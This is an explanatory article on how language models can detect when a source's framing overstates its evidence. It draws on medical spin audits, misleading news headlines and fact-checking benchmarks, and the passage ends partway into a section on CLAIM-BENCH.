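# Training language models to notice when a source's evidence undercuts its own framing

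## What it means for a source's evidence to undercut its framing

Large language models now summarize news articles, reports and scientific papers for many readers. Some of these sources state their facts correctly but lead readers to a conclusion that the facts do not support. If a model summarizes such a source without comment, it passes on the unsupported conclusion. But a model that doubts every source casts suspicion on sound findings. Researchers have begun to measure both failures and to ask whether training can reduce the first without causing the second.

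### A breast cancer trial

In 2002, Osborne and colleagues published a trial comparing the drugs fulvestrant and anastrozole in 400 postmenopausal women whose advanced breast cancer had worsened despite earlier hormone treatment. Their main measure was time to progression, or how long a patient lived without the cancer getting worse. Their abstract concluded that fulvestrant was "at least as effective" as anastrozole, with the results "slightly favoring" fulvestrant. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints this abstract, with the drugs' names masked, as one of the texts used to test whether language models fall for slanted medical reporting.

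The main result was a hazard ratio of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14, P = .43). The hazard ratio here compares how fast the cancer progressed in the two groups, and 0.92 means the rate was about 8% lower in the women on fulvestrant. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio above 1 would favor anastrozole.

The other two figures concern how much of that 8% could be chance. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the P value as the probability of a result at least as far from the prediction as the one observed, if every assumption behind the calculation were correct. One of those assumptions is that the drugs do not differ. So if the drugs were equally good, about 43 in every 100 such trials would produce a difference this large or larger. The confidence interval, the range of effect sizes that fit the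 data reasonably well by the usual cut-off, runs from a progression rate 26% lower on fulvestrant to one 14% higher.

"At least as effective" means that the new drug is not worse, or not worse by an amount that matters, which statisticians call non-inferiority. Cuzick and Sasieni (2022), in *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*, stress that researchers must specify a margin for how much worse would still be acceptable, and that the confidence interval must show that any shortfall is within that margin. The abstract gives no margin, so a reader cannot tell whether a 14% higher rate is tolerable. The absence of a significant difference doesn't establish non-inferiority either, because a trial too small to detect a real difference would also find no significant one. *Moderate to high levels of spin in studies comparing open and arthroscopic Latarjet procedures* (2026), a review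 of shoulder surgery research, uses a checklist of misleading practices that includes claiming equivalence from nonsignificant results with wide confidence intervals.

The "slightly favoring" part is based on other numbers. Median time to progression was 5.4 months on fulvestrant and 3.4 on anastrozole, but a median is only one point on a curve. In its assessment of the drug, the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2005) noted that the two curves were similar and that the gap at the medians did not last. Tumors responded to treatment in 17.5% of patients in each group. The only statistically significant advantage was in how long those responses lasted (a ratio of 1.35, P < .01), which the researchers had listed as a secondary measure.

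A later team rewrote the abstract to remove the slant. Their version concludes that fulvestrant "was not more effective" than anastrozole, which, taken literally, goes too far in the other direction. A P value above .05 does not show that an effect is absent, as Greenland and colleagues stress, and the interval still includes a 26% lower rate of progression. The trial did not show either drug to be better on the main measure, and it left open a modest difference either way. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (2025) estimates that about 81% of psychology articles that discussed a nonsignificant effect may have treated it as no effect. Anyone who uses corrected texts as model answers for training therefore has to check the corrections too.

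### Framing, evidence and mismatch

A source's framing is the overall conclusion that its headline, abstract, emphasis and wording lead a reader to draw. Its evidence is whatever the source offers that bears on that conclusion, such as measurements, quotations, descriptions of method and qualifications. A mismatch occurs when the evidence does not support the framing, or supports only a weaker or narrower version of it.

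Medical researchers use the word "spin" for a common form of this mismatch, in which reporting makes a treatment look better than the trial's results warrant. Chiu and colleagues (2017), in *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, extend the term to any reporting practice that misleads readers into viewing the results more favorably. Overstatement is a broader term still, for a claim that is worded more strongly or more broadly than its evidence allows but is not plainly false. Neither term implies bad faith. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, define spin as "intentional or unintentional", and a model can point out a mismatch without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

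Mismatches come in several kinds, and news headlines provide short examples of most of them. The simplest is contradiction. In 2017 a Swedish newspaper announced that Volvo would stop developing cars with internal combustion engines. *Incongruent Headlines* (Chesney, Liakata and colleagues, 2017) points out that the company had promised only that every new model from 2019 would have an electric motor, and many would keep a petrol or diesel engine as well. In other cases, the article contains nothing to support the headline. A Guardian headline once attributed to the statistician David Spiegelhalter the view that an English lockdown "was needed". According to *The media must stop using misleading headlines* (2021), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, the article quoted no such statement and Spiegelhalter had not made one.

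More often the headline overstates the strength or scope of a finding. MailOnline told readers in 2020 that the coronavirus "IS causing" an inflammatory fever in some children, but three bullet points later it said "may". The Sun overstated scope when it warned people who snore that they could be three times more likely to die of Covid, but the research covered only people diagnosed with obstructive sleep apnoea. A headline can also have both faults. The Express ran "Air pollution now leading cause of lung cancer" over an article in which an expert called it "a leading environmental cause" of cancer deaths. The editor had dropped "environmental", the word that excluded smoking from the comparison.

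A source's framing can also present correlation as cause. Yun and colleagues note that spin is usually defined to include claiming causation when the study's design cannot support it, as when researchers only observe that two things occur together. A headline can imply causation through timing alone. The Independent's headline "France sees 70 cases linked to schools days after reopening" suggested that reopening had spread the virus, but the article explained lower down that those people had probably caught it before the schools reopened.

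The breast cancer abstract emphasizes a favorable secondary result, and Yun and colleagues reproduce a starker example. Researchers tested a technique for use alongside colposcopy, an examination of the cervix for precancerous changes. In women with mildly abnormal earlier results, adding the technique raised detection from 11.4% to 14.4%, and the researchers concluded that this was a clinically meaningful increase for that group. Across all women in the trial, detection was 21.8% with the technique and 19.9% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

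Finally, a source can omit context from its framing but include it further down. The Russian state outlet RT reported in a headline that an Austrian lawmaker had tested cola for Covid, got a positive result and declared testing "worthless". RT didn't mention until the last paragraph that the lawmaker had skipped an important step of the test.

These kinds overlap, and the French example belongs under two of them. They are also hard to detect automatically, because the fault lies in how the framing relates to the evidence. Chesney and colleagues describe software that recognized clickbait with 93% accuracy from 14 features of style, such as teasing pronouns and numbers. The air pollution headline has almost none of those features, so a reader or a model has to compare it with the article. Looking for disagreement isn't enough, since a headline can exaggerate an article's findings without contradicting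 them.

### Fact-checking and faithfulness

Fact-checking is a related task, but it tests a claim against outside evidence, so its verdict can differ from a verdict on the source alone. The EMA, for example, had more evidence than the abstract provides. It reviewed two similar trials designed to show that fulvestrant was better than anastrozole, and neither did. The manufacturer then claimed non-inferiority instead. Independent experts who had not seen the results set the margin retrospectively, at a hazard ratio no higher than 1.25. The two trials combined gave a hazard ratio of 0.95, with an interval of 0.82 to 1.10, and the agency accepted the claim. A fact-checker with the EMA's review could reasonably rate "at least as effective" as supported. The abstract still does not establish that claim, and a model that reports the mismatch is commenting on how well the abstract supports the claim,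 not on whether the claim is true.

Outside evidence needs the same careful reading. The EMA also applied a stricter margin, which required the inverse ratio, anastrozole over fulvestrant, to stay above 0.92. The lower limit of the interval was 0.91, yet the agency concluded that the drug had passed.

A claim can also pass a fact-check and still mislead. The RT headline was accurate in the narrow sense that the lawmaker did make the claim. *RCMN* (2026), a dataset built from fact-checkers' records, accordingly treats misleadingness as separate from their verdicts.

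A summary is faithful if it agrees with the text it summarizes, whether or not that text is sound. *Why is this misleading?* (2023), a study of errors in news headlines, includes an unfaithful headline that gives the musician Rod Temperton's age at death as 89, where the article has 66. A faithfulness checker is designed to catch such errors. It would find nothing wrong with a summary of the breast cancer abstract that repeated "at least as effective", because the words are in the source. A faithful summary can therefore pass on the source's spin, as human authors also do. *Fulvestrant is an effective and well-tolerated endocrine therapy for postmenopausal women* (Vergote and Robertson, 2004) reviewed both trials and repeated the phrase. Its closing paragraph changed this to "equal efficacy", a stronger claim that neither the trials nor the pooled data had established.

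### What a summarizer can do with a mismatch

Suppose a user asks a model for a two-sentence summary of the abstract. The model can repeat the framing and write that fulvestrant was at least as effective as anastrozole, with slightly better results. It can instead report the authors' conclusion that fulvestrant is at least as effective, then add that the trial found no significant difference in time to progression and that the abstract gives no margin for judging whether the drug might be slightly worse. Or it can substitute its own conclusion and write that fulvestrant worked no better than anastrozole, as though the authors had reported that.

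Reporting a source's framing together with its data is a better default for a summary than silently substituting the model's own conclusion, though a user who asks only what the authors claim should get just that. Silent substitution is shorter by a clause, and when the model is right, it leaves the reader with a more accurate belief than the authors would have. But it also misleads the reader about what the authors concluded and hides the fact that the model made a judgment, so the reader can't check it. When the model is wrong, nothing in the summary reveals the error. In this case, the substituted sentence would repeat the rewritten abstract's mistake of treating an inconclusive result as a negative one.

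A miss is a mismatch between a source's evidence and its framing that the model does not report. A false alarm is a mismatch that the model reports when the evidence supports the framing. Contrarian bias is a tendency to doubt or contradict sources regardless of their evidence. A model with a strong contrarian bias would do well on the breast cancer abstract, but it would also object to a claim of benefit in a hypothetical trial where a confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.85 supported that claim. A test made up only of slanted sources could not distinguish such a model from a careful one.

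### Prompted and unprompted detection

Prompted detection means finding a mismatch when asked to look for one. Unprompted detection means noticing and reporting a mismatch while doing another task, such as summarizing. The question "does this abstract contain spin?" makes detection easier because it names the kind of fault and implies that one may be present. A request for a summary gives neither hint, so the model has to compare the conclusion with the numbers unprompted, then judge that the discrepancy is worth mentioning. If the summary omits it, an observer cannot tell from the text alone which step failed. People who want a summary seldom suspect the source beforehand, so ordinary use depends on unprompted detection.

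Models can be much better at finding an error when asked to look for one than at raising it unprompted. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) covers a related problem, testing 15 models on requests that contain a mistaken premise. OpenAI's GPT-4o objected unprompted in 11.0% of cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 in 40.5%. Rates were substantially higher when the instructions told the models to check for errors. Yun and colleagues found a similar gap with medical spin, which models could often identify when asked but still carried into their plain-language summaries.

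Newer models still miss many flaws. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 of them on 400 pairs of requests for recommendations, each with a sound request and a version containing a planted flaw. Without any instruction to check, the models caught 49.45% of the flawed requests and wrongly objected to 0.55% of the sound ones, so nearly all their errors were misses. These rates may not carry over to summaries, because a flawed request is different from a slanted source.

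## Audits of how often papers, press releases and headlines outrun their evidence

Researchers estimate how common mismatches are through audits, in which trained readers compare the claims in a set of published texts with the evidence behind them. Randomized medical trials suit this method well because researchers normally name a trial's main measure in advance, so an auditor can check the conclusion against the result on that measure.

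### Spin in medical papers

In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010) examined 616 trial reports published in December 2006 and kept the 72 with a clearly identified primary outcome and a nonsignificant result for it. Two readers used a standard form to check each report for passages that presented the treatment as beneficial despite that result or drew attention away from it.

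The abstract's conclusions contained spin in 42 of the 72 reports (58%, 95% confidence interval 46% to 70%). Spin was less common in the abstracts' results sections (27 reports) and in the titles (13). At least 15 abstracts therefore had spin in the conclusions but not in the results, and a careful reader could catch those from the abstract alone.

Later audits of such "null" trials, those with no significant difference on the main measure, report widely different rates of spin. Chiu and colleagues gathered five measurements of how often abstracts contained spin, ranging from 40% to 68% with a median of 60.5%. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found spin in the abstract conclusions of 48% of 93 trials. Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, found it in 35 of 66 abstracts (53%) from allergy and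 immunology.

Rates are lower in some prominent journals. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* reports spin in 33% of abstracts in that field's five highest-impact journals. Muller, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Do infographics 'spin' the findings of health and medical research?*, found a rate of 26% among 119 null trials from journals in the top fifth of their fields. They used much the same definition as the 2010 audit, so it probably does not explain their much lower rate. The choice of journals might, but the trials were also more than a decade newer.

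How an audit defines spin explains some of the highest figures. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* counts an abstract as spin if it doesn't mention adverse events, and 90% of its 160 abstracts didn't. That omission matters to patients, but it doesn't make the abstract's conclusion unsupported. A more relevant finding is that 77% of the abstracts presented nonsignificant results too enthusiastically.

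Comparisons between audits can also mislead when they don't specify which part of a paper each figure covers. *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* reports spin in 88% of 147 hip and knee studies and contrasts this with 37.5% of abstracts in the 2010 audit. But the 37.5% figure covers only the abstracts' results sections, and 58% of their conclusions had spin.

The measured rate of spin depends just as much on which trials an audit includes. Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, audited 71 trials of treatments for a blood cancer, whether or not the treatment had succeeded. They found spin in 25 of them (35%): 14 of the 22 null trials (64%), 9 of the 46 with a significant main result (20%), and 2 of the 3 with no assessable main result.

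Singstock and colleagues also recorded whether each trial's conclusion agreed with its main result. It did in 63 of the 71 trials, so only 11% failed this stricter test. Most of the spin was optimistic wording, such as calling a nonsignificant result "encouraging", or emphasis on secondary findings. A two-sentence summary should clearly mention when a conclusion departs from the main result, but whether it should also mention a hopeful adjective is debatable.

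Industry funding is a poor predictor of spin. Chiu and colleagues pooled seven reports covering 1,110 studies and found spin about as often in industry-funded studies as in others (ratio 1.08, interval 0.87 to 1.34). In the myeloma audit, trials with only nonprofit funding had more spin than trials with industry money, but fewer of them had succeeded. The difference in spin was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for success and other factors. A model that treated a drug company's name as a sign of spin would raise false alarms without catching many more real cases.

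The problem extends beyond randomized trials to nonrandomized studies and to reviews that pool many studies. Chiu and colleagues describe a set of 128 abstracts of nonrandomized studies, 53% of which used causal language that the design could not justify. *Spin in Abstracts of Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses of Melanoma Therapies* found spin in 76 of 200 abstracts.

A model that reads only the abstract will miss some spin, because abstracts can leave out nonsignificant results. In one set of 43 wound care trials, 32 papers reported at least one nonsignificant result in the main text, but only 12 abstracts did.

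### Where exaggeration enters the news

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, compared press releases and news stories with the papers behind them. They collected 462 releases on health-related research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, and 668 news stories about the same research. Coders rated how strongly each text worded its main claims. For causal claims from correlational studies, they used a seven-point scale that ranked "linked to" below "might increase" and "might increase" below "increases". A release or story counted as exaggerated if its claim was stronger than the paper's. Second coders repeated between a fifth and about a quarter of the work and agreed with the first in 91% of cases.

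| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases | News stories after an exaggerated release | News stories after a release without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice than the paper gave | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claim from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Stronger claim about humans from nonhuman research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Multiplying these rates by the number of stories in each group suggests that roughly 70% to 85% of the exaggerated stories, depending on the kind of exaggeration, followed an exaggerated press release. The study was observational, so it cannot prove that journalists copied the error; a press officer and a reporter might each overstate a striking correlation independently. But reporters often work from releases, and copying is the simplest explanation for such large differences.

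Some of the spin starts even earlier, in the paper. Sumner and colleagues cite a study by Yavchitz and colleagues that compared 41 news stories about trials with the journal abstracts behind them. The news contained spin that the abstract lacked in only four cases.

Exaggeration did not clearly win the universities more news coverage. Newspapers and broadcasters' websites covered 57% of the releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Exaggeration may also be declining. In *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2020) built software to find exaggerated causal claims in health press releases and saw a decrease over time, which they could not explain.

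These press-release studies measure how far a release exaggerates the paper, which is slightly different from a mismatch between a text's evidence and its framing. Sumner and colleagues used the paper as their baseline, so they counted a release that repeated the paper's spin as sound. A release can also exaggerate the paper without containing a mismatch. If it turns a correlation into a cause and never describes the study's design, nothing in its text contradicts the claim. Caveats were rare in the releases, so this was probably common. A model that summarizes such a release could point out that the release gives no evidence of causation, but the model would need the paper to know that the researchers had claimed less.

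### Headlines and their own articles

A press release can also contradict itself. In 2020 a University of Warwick headline said that a British restaurant discount scheme had driven new Covid infections up "by between 8 and 17%". The text below it attributed 8 to 17% of newly detected infection clusters to the scheme, which is a different quantity. Full Fact, which documented the case, thinks the headline may have led several news outlets to repeat the error.

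Newspapers also produce similar mismatches on their own. In a front-page headline, the Daily Mail said travellers were "set to get free" Covid test kits, but the article's fourth paragraph said only that ministers were considering the idea. Yorkshire Live's headline for a list of restaurants with poor hygiene ratings seemed to condemn every business in the district. Full Fact chose these examples because they were misleading, so they don't show how common such headlines are.

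In *Not all Fake News is Written*, Sung, Boyd-Graber and Hassan (2023) measured how often the headlines of news videos are misleading. They used 2,247 videos that 52 outlets, some reliable and some unreliable, posted on Facebook between 2014 and 2016. Three crowd workers per video considered what the headline claimed, then watched the video and judged whether it supported the claim. By majority vote, 341 headlines (15%) were misleading. The rate was 29% among outlets that exist only as websites.

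The 15% figure is less certain than it looks. The workers were unanimous about only 159 of the misleading headlines, or 7% of the whole set, and they disagreed about roughly 30% of all the videos. When they agreed that a headline misled, they often disagreed about why. Sung and colleagues also counted "I don't know" as a vote for misleading. For example, a headline about Michelle Obama speaking to college freshmen counted as misleading because the video did not make clear whether any freshmen were there. Such a headline goes beyond its evidence and so fits the definition of a mismatch, but few readers would feel deceived by it.

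Auditors can cover far more headlines if they judge only the wording. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) classifies 63,926 Chinese headlines by how sensational they are. The two most sensational categories, which include threats and suspense, account for 6.8% of headlines from the state news agency Xinhua and 17.2% from the regional site Jingchu Net. Across all outlets, the share was highest for health news, at 25.2%. These figures can't be used to estimate how often headlines fail to match the evidence, because an alarming event may justify an alarming headline, and a calm headline can be wrong, as the Volvo one was.

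### What mismatches do to human readers

The best evidence that spin changes expert judgment comes from a randomized trial that Boutron and colleagues published in 2014. They took 30 abstracts that overstated the treatment's benefit in cancer trials with null results, including the fulvestrant abstract. As Yun and colleagues describe, Boutron's team then wrote a neutral version of each abstract, within 25 words of the original's length, and replaced the treatments' names with generic labels.

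The team randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read an abstract with spin or one without, 150 to each group. According to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, the clinicians included trial investigators and people who had written trial reports, so they had more practice with such texts than most doctors. They rated the treatment's likely benefit, the study's rigor and importance, and their interest in the full article and in a further trial, each from 0 to 10.

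Clinicians who read the abstract with spin rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35) than those who read the version without spin. They also rated the trial 0.59 points lower for rigor, but were 0.77 points more interested in reading the full article. Some may have noticed a weakness in the abstract but not discounted its conclusion enough.

The average effect is modest, and its interval nearly reaches zero. It also reflects changes in content as well as tone. The neutral fulvestrant abstract adds death rates and a second nonsignificant measure, and it drops the clinical benefit figures. Its conclusion is also too negative. If other rewritten abstracts lean the same way, part of the 0.71-point effect comes from making treatments look worse than the evidence warranted. The result still provides a human benchmark for the same texts, and Yun and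 colleagues later used it to compare language models with clinicians.

The trial measured ratings, not treatment decisions. It was the only randomized test of how spin affects readers that Chiu and colleagues found when they searched the literature up to late 2016.

Headline experiments test what happens when the reader also has the accurate article. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, gave readers articles under headlines that emphasized a secondary detail instead of the main point. The headlines affected what people remembered and inferred, even though the article text could have corrected their mistakes. Outside the laboratory, many people read only the headlines. In a 2014 survey of 1,492 American adults cited by Full Fact, 58% had not gone beyond the headlines in the previous week. Experts can rely on headlines too. A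 scientist who advised the British government shared the Guardian's article about David Spiegelhalter on Twitter and quoted its mistaken headline.

### The rate in ordinary reading

None of these audits measures how often someone reading a normal mix of sources meets a mismatch. Many of the medical samples consist of null trials, which auditors chose because spin was likely there. The press releases come from 20 British universities in a single year, and the videos come from the period around an American election. None of the audits covers the executive summaries of policy or think-tank reports, where a mismatch could influence legislation, and applying a rate from medicine to them would be a mistake. The audits also do not weight texts by readership, so an obscure trial counts as much as a famous one.

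The auditors' judgments are also uncertain. In 23 of the 34 audits of published papers that Chiu and colleagues reviewed, the auditors used a form they had written themselves, and fewer than half of those forms had been piloted or checked for reliability. Only two audits hid the authors, funder or journal from the coders. Coders who expect spin from a certain source may find more of it there.

Mismatches between framing and evidence therefore plausibly occur in anywhere from a few percent of ordinary sources, if only clear contradictions count, to a third or more, if every hopeful phrase counts. The true rate matters to anyone building an automatic checker, because the rarer mismatches are, the larger the share of its warnings that will be false alarms.

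## What fact-checking and claim-evidence datasets test

Careful audits are slow and small, so researchers often test language models on larger collections of claims that people have already compared with evidence. Most of these collections test something narrower than the ability to notice mismatches between a source's framing and its evidence, even though a good score can seem to show that ability. A few recent collections come closer.

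### Supported, refuted or not enough information

In the standard fact-checking task, a system receives a claim and decides whether the evidence supports it, refutes it or does not contain enough information either way. Most systems first search a collection of documents for relevant passages. A model then reads the claim and the passages and picks one of the three labels.

This format became standard with *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of about 185,000 claims that annotators wrote by rewording or altering Wikipedia sentences. Annotators who did not know the original sentence then labeled each claim and marked the Wikipedia sentences that supported or refuted it.

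SciFact applies the same format to the life sciences. In *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) had experts write claims based on sentences in which papers cite earlier work. An expert then created false claims by rewriting true ones, mostly by reversing the direction of an effect. The dataset has about 1,400 claims, with evidence drawn from a pool of 5,183 abstracts.

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 real claims taken from the work of 50 fact-checking organizations. One annotator rewrote each claim so that it made sense alone, for example by adding which country's unemployment it referred to. A second broke the fact-checker's reasoning into questions, about 2.6 per claim, and answered them from web pages published before the claim. A third saw only the questions and answers and chose a verdict. If the second and third annotators disagreed, new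 annotators repeated both steps, and if they also disagreed, the team dropped the claim. Dropping these claims left the dataset with fewer of the borderline cases that make ordinary reading hard.

AVeriTeC has a fourth label, for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking. It covers claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out important context, which makes it the closest of these labels to a mismatch. Only 6.3% of the 1,000 test claims have this label, so a system that never used it would lose little accuracy. Some of those claims are also cases where honest sources disagree.

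Scores on these datasets vary widely with the system and the scoring rule. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared systems on SciFact and found that the best got 70% of verdicts right and the runner-up got 57%. On AVeriTeC's 500 development claims, *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists 75.2% for the best system and 53.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o working without evidence. Answering "refuted" every time would get 61.0%, because fact-checkers mostly choose claims they suspect are false. The systems tested all use models that are old by late-2026 standards, so newer ones would probably do better.

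Results from the yearly AVeriTeC competition look lower because a correct verdict counts only if the system also found adequate evidence. In 2025 the organizers required openly available models and allowed less than a minute per claim (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). The winner scored 0.33 and the organizers' baseline 0.20 (*AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, 2025). Under the previous year's method of judging evidence, the baseline would have ranked first of the seven systems and the winner fifth. In a 2026 competition on claims that combine text and images, the winner scored 0.5455 (Cao, Deng and colleagues, *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, 2026).

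Much of such a score depends on how well the system searches. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with the evidence annotators had marked, verdict accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points. A model summarizing an article already has the article's evidence, so search failures reveal little about how well it would do.

### Why a good score need not carry over

In all three datasets, someone has already chosen the claim and written it as a sentence. A reader of an article first has to work out what the headline, opening and emphasis together imply. The misleading part of the RT headline about the cola test was the suggestion that Covid tests don't work. A fact-checking system given only the literal sentence would not have received that suggestion as a claim to check.

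The datasets also keep the claim and the evidence in separate documents and treat the evidence as trustworthy. In a mismatch, the framing and the evidence come from the same document, and the framing is in doubt. Suppose a system trained on SciFact received the claim that fulvestrant is at least as effective as anastrozole, with the 2002 trial's abstract as evidence. The system would probably answer "supported" and cite the abstract's last sentence, which states exactly that conclusion. The task's rules would count this answer as correct.

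A third difficulty is that a model can sometimes guess the label without reading any evidence. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah et al., 2019) found that classifiers that saw only the claims in FEVER came close to the best systems that used evidence. People writing false claims for the dataset often added phrases like "did not", which the classifiers learned to associate with "refuted". VitaminC, a later dataset, blocks this shortcut by pairing the same claim with contrasting versions of the evidence.

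How well a model can do by reading only the claim depends on the dataset. Usmanova and colleagues included ClimateCheck, which pairs social media claims about climate with scientific abstracts. The most accurate model on ClimateCheck saw only the claims and reached 61.8%. It beat large language models and competition winners that had evidence to read, partly because those systems' searches returned poor evidence that misled them. On SciFact, models that saw only the claim stayed below 47%, far behind the best system with evidence. SciFact was designed to avoid false claims that an obvious word would give away.

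### Headlines with foreign paragraphs

Research on incongruent headlines is closer to the topic because the headline and the article belong to one document. The main obstacle is a shortage of examples. Sung and colleagues' hand-labeled videos, for instance, include too few misleading headlines to train a large classifier from scratch.

In *Detecting Incongruity between News Headline and Body Text via a Deep Hierarchical Encoder*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2019) created mismatches automatically by inserting paragraphs from other articles into some Korean news articles. They labeled the altered articles incongruent with their headlines and the rest congruent. Nobody had to read the articles to label them, so the corpus could grow to more than a million headline-body pairs.

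These artificial cases are easier to detect than real misleading headlines. A paragraph from another story usually has different people, places and vocabulary, so a model can notice that it doesn't belong with the others without using the headline. In the Volvo case, by contrast, the headline and the article describe the same company and announcement, and the error in the Express headline on air pollution was a single missing word.

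The artificial cases also differ from real ones in that the article was damaged and the headline was originally accurate, whereas a real misleading headline misdescribes an intact article. Some of the untouched articles also have misleading headlines. If newspaper headlines mislead at even half the 15% rate that Sung and colleagues measured for videos, tens of thousands of articles in a corpus of this size would have the wrong label, and a model trained on it would learn to accept their headlines.

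### False claims that cite real studies

Health misinformation often cites a real paper for a claim the paper does not support. *MISSCI* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) collected 184 such claims from HealthFeedback, a site where scientists review health claims. Three master's students, two in biology and one in linguistics, used the site's explanations to reconstruct the argument behind each claim.

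One of the claims is that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. It relies on a 2005 laboratory study of a related drug, chloroquine. The reconstruction starts from the accurate premise that chloroquine reduced infection with a coronavirus. In the study's figures, the highest doses blocked up to 94% of the infection. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the researchers worked with cells in a dish and with the virus that caused the SARS outbreak, not the one that causes COVID-19.

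The claim follows from the premise only if the reader accepts several unstated premises. One is that a drug that works on cultured cells will work in a human body, because the body is made of cells. Missci labels this a fallacy of composition, which means assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole. Another is that the two viruses respond in the same way, and a third is that the two drugs do. Both of these are false equivalences. Once a model states these premises, most readers can see what is wrong with the claim.

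The same analysis works for a source that misleads about its own results. In the fulvestrant abstract, the accurate premise is that time to progression did not differ significantly, and the hidden premise is that a drug is not worse if a trial fails to show a significant difference. Missci does not include such cases because it assumes that every cited study is trustworthy and that the error comes from whoever cited it.

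Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 the claim, the accurate premise and the detail from the study that exposes the gap, then asked for the hidden premise and the type of fallacy. With the best prompt, GPT-4's first answer named an accepted fallacy for 32% of the gaps. This rose to up to 77% when it received the hidden premise and only had to name the fallacy.

The 32% probably understates GPT-4's ability. Fallacy types overlap, and the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 87% of the premises GPT-4 wrote with one prompt were plausible. People found the task hard too. A single annotator identified on average 72.5% of the gaps in the final version.

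Training can make a model much better at naming fallacies. In *MisSynth*, Poliakov and Shvai (2025) trained a small Llama model on artificial examples and raised its F1 score on Missci by more than 35 points. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of right answers that it finds. But every argument was known in advance to contain a fallacy, so this gain does not show that the model could tell a flawed argument from a sound one.

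### What happens when the model reads the study

Missci's short paraphrases make the gaps easy to see because they are based on text that fact-checkers wrote to explain those gaps. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou, et al., 2024) introduced a follow-up, MissciPlus, that replaced the paraphrases with passages from the studies themselves. With these passages, the paper could also test ordinary fact-checking models on the claims.

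Success on the standard task can carry over poorly. A model trained on SciFact got 88.9% of that dataset's labels right, but accepted 55.5% of the 84 false claims in the MissciPlus test set. Models trained on other health datasets accepted between 37% and 49%. The scoring was somewhat harsh, because a claim counted as accepted if the model found support in one of about six passages and no contradiction in the rest. Still, a careful reader of all the passages would have accepted almost none of the claims.

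Large language models recognized many of the claims from memory, and reading the study made them more likely to call the claims true. GPT-4 called 3.6% of the false claims true without evidence and 27.4% with the passages. For a small Llama 3 model, the share rose from 8.3% to 44.4%. The same Llama model also accepted more of 100 true claims from other datasets, rising from 68.7% to 80.3%. It seems to have treated any scientific text on the subject as a reason to accept the claim, whether or not the text supported it.

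Newer models show the same pattern. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B on the 84 claims. The table gives the share of false claims that each model labeled correct, first from memory and then with the full study and detailed fact-checking instructions.

| Model | From memory | With the cited study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.5% | 15.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.7% | 38.6% |
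| Qwen3-32B | 4.8% | 23.8% |

The instructions differed between the two conditions, which may account for part of the increase. The models may also have seen HealthFeedback's reviews during training, so their performance from memory is weak evidence of how they would judge a new claim. The right-hand column is more relevant for a model that summarizes unfamiliar sources.

Ghafoor and colleagues scored the models differently, by how often they answered "incorrect". Detailed instructions raised GPT-5's score on the full studies from 32.5% to 74.6%, but the share of false claims it accepted fell only from 20.6% to 15.9%. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5 answering "incorrect" for claims it had previously labeled "not enough information". The earlier label is defensible when the only evidence for a Covid cure is a study of cells and a different virus.

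Neither version of the dataset includes accurate claims, so neither can reveal false alarms. In a preliminary experiment for MissciPlus, Glockner and colleagues asked language models which fallacies a claim involved. The models found at least one in 85% to 99% of the false claims, but also in 78% to 99% of true claims taken from elsewhere. Because a question that presupposes a fault produces so many false alarms, a useful test has to leave open whether there is one.

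### Claims and evidence inside a paper

CLAIM-BENCH is closer in structure to a mismatch, because each claim and its evidence come from the same paper. In *Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025), four PhD students marked claims in 100 papers on AI, most from 2024, and linked each claim to the passages that bear on it. Six language models then read the papers and had to find the same claims and passages.

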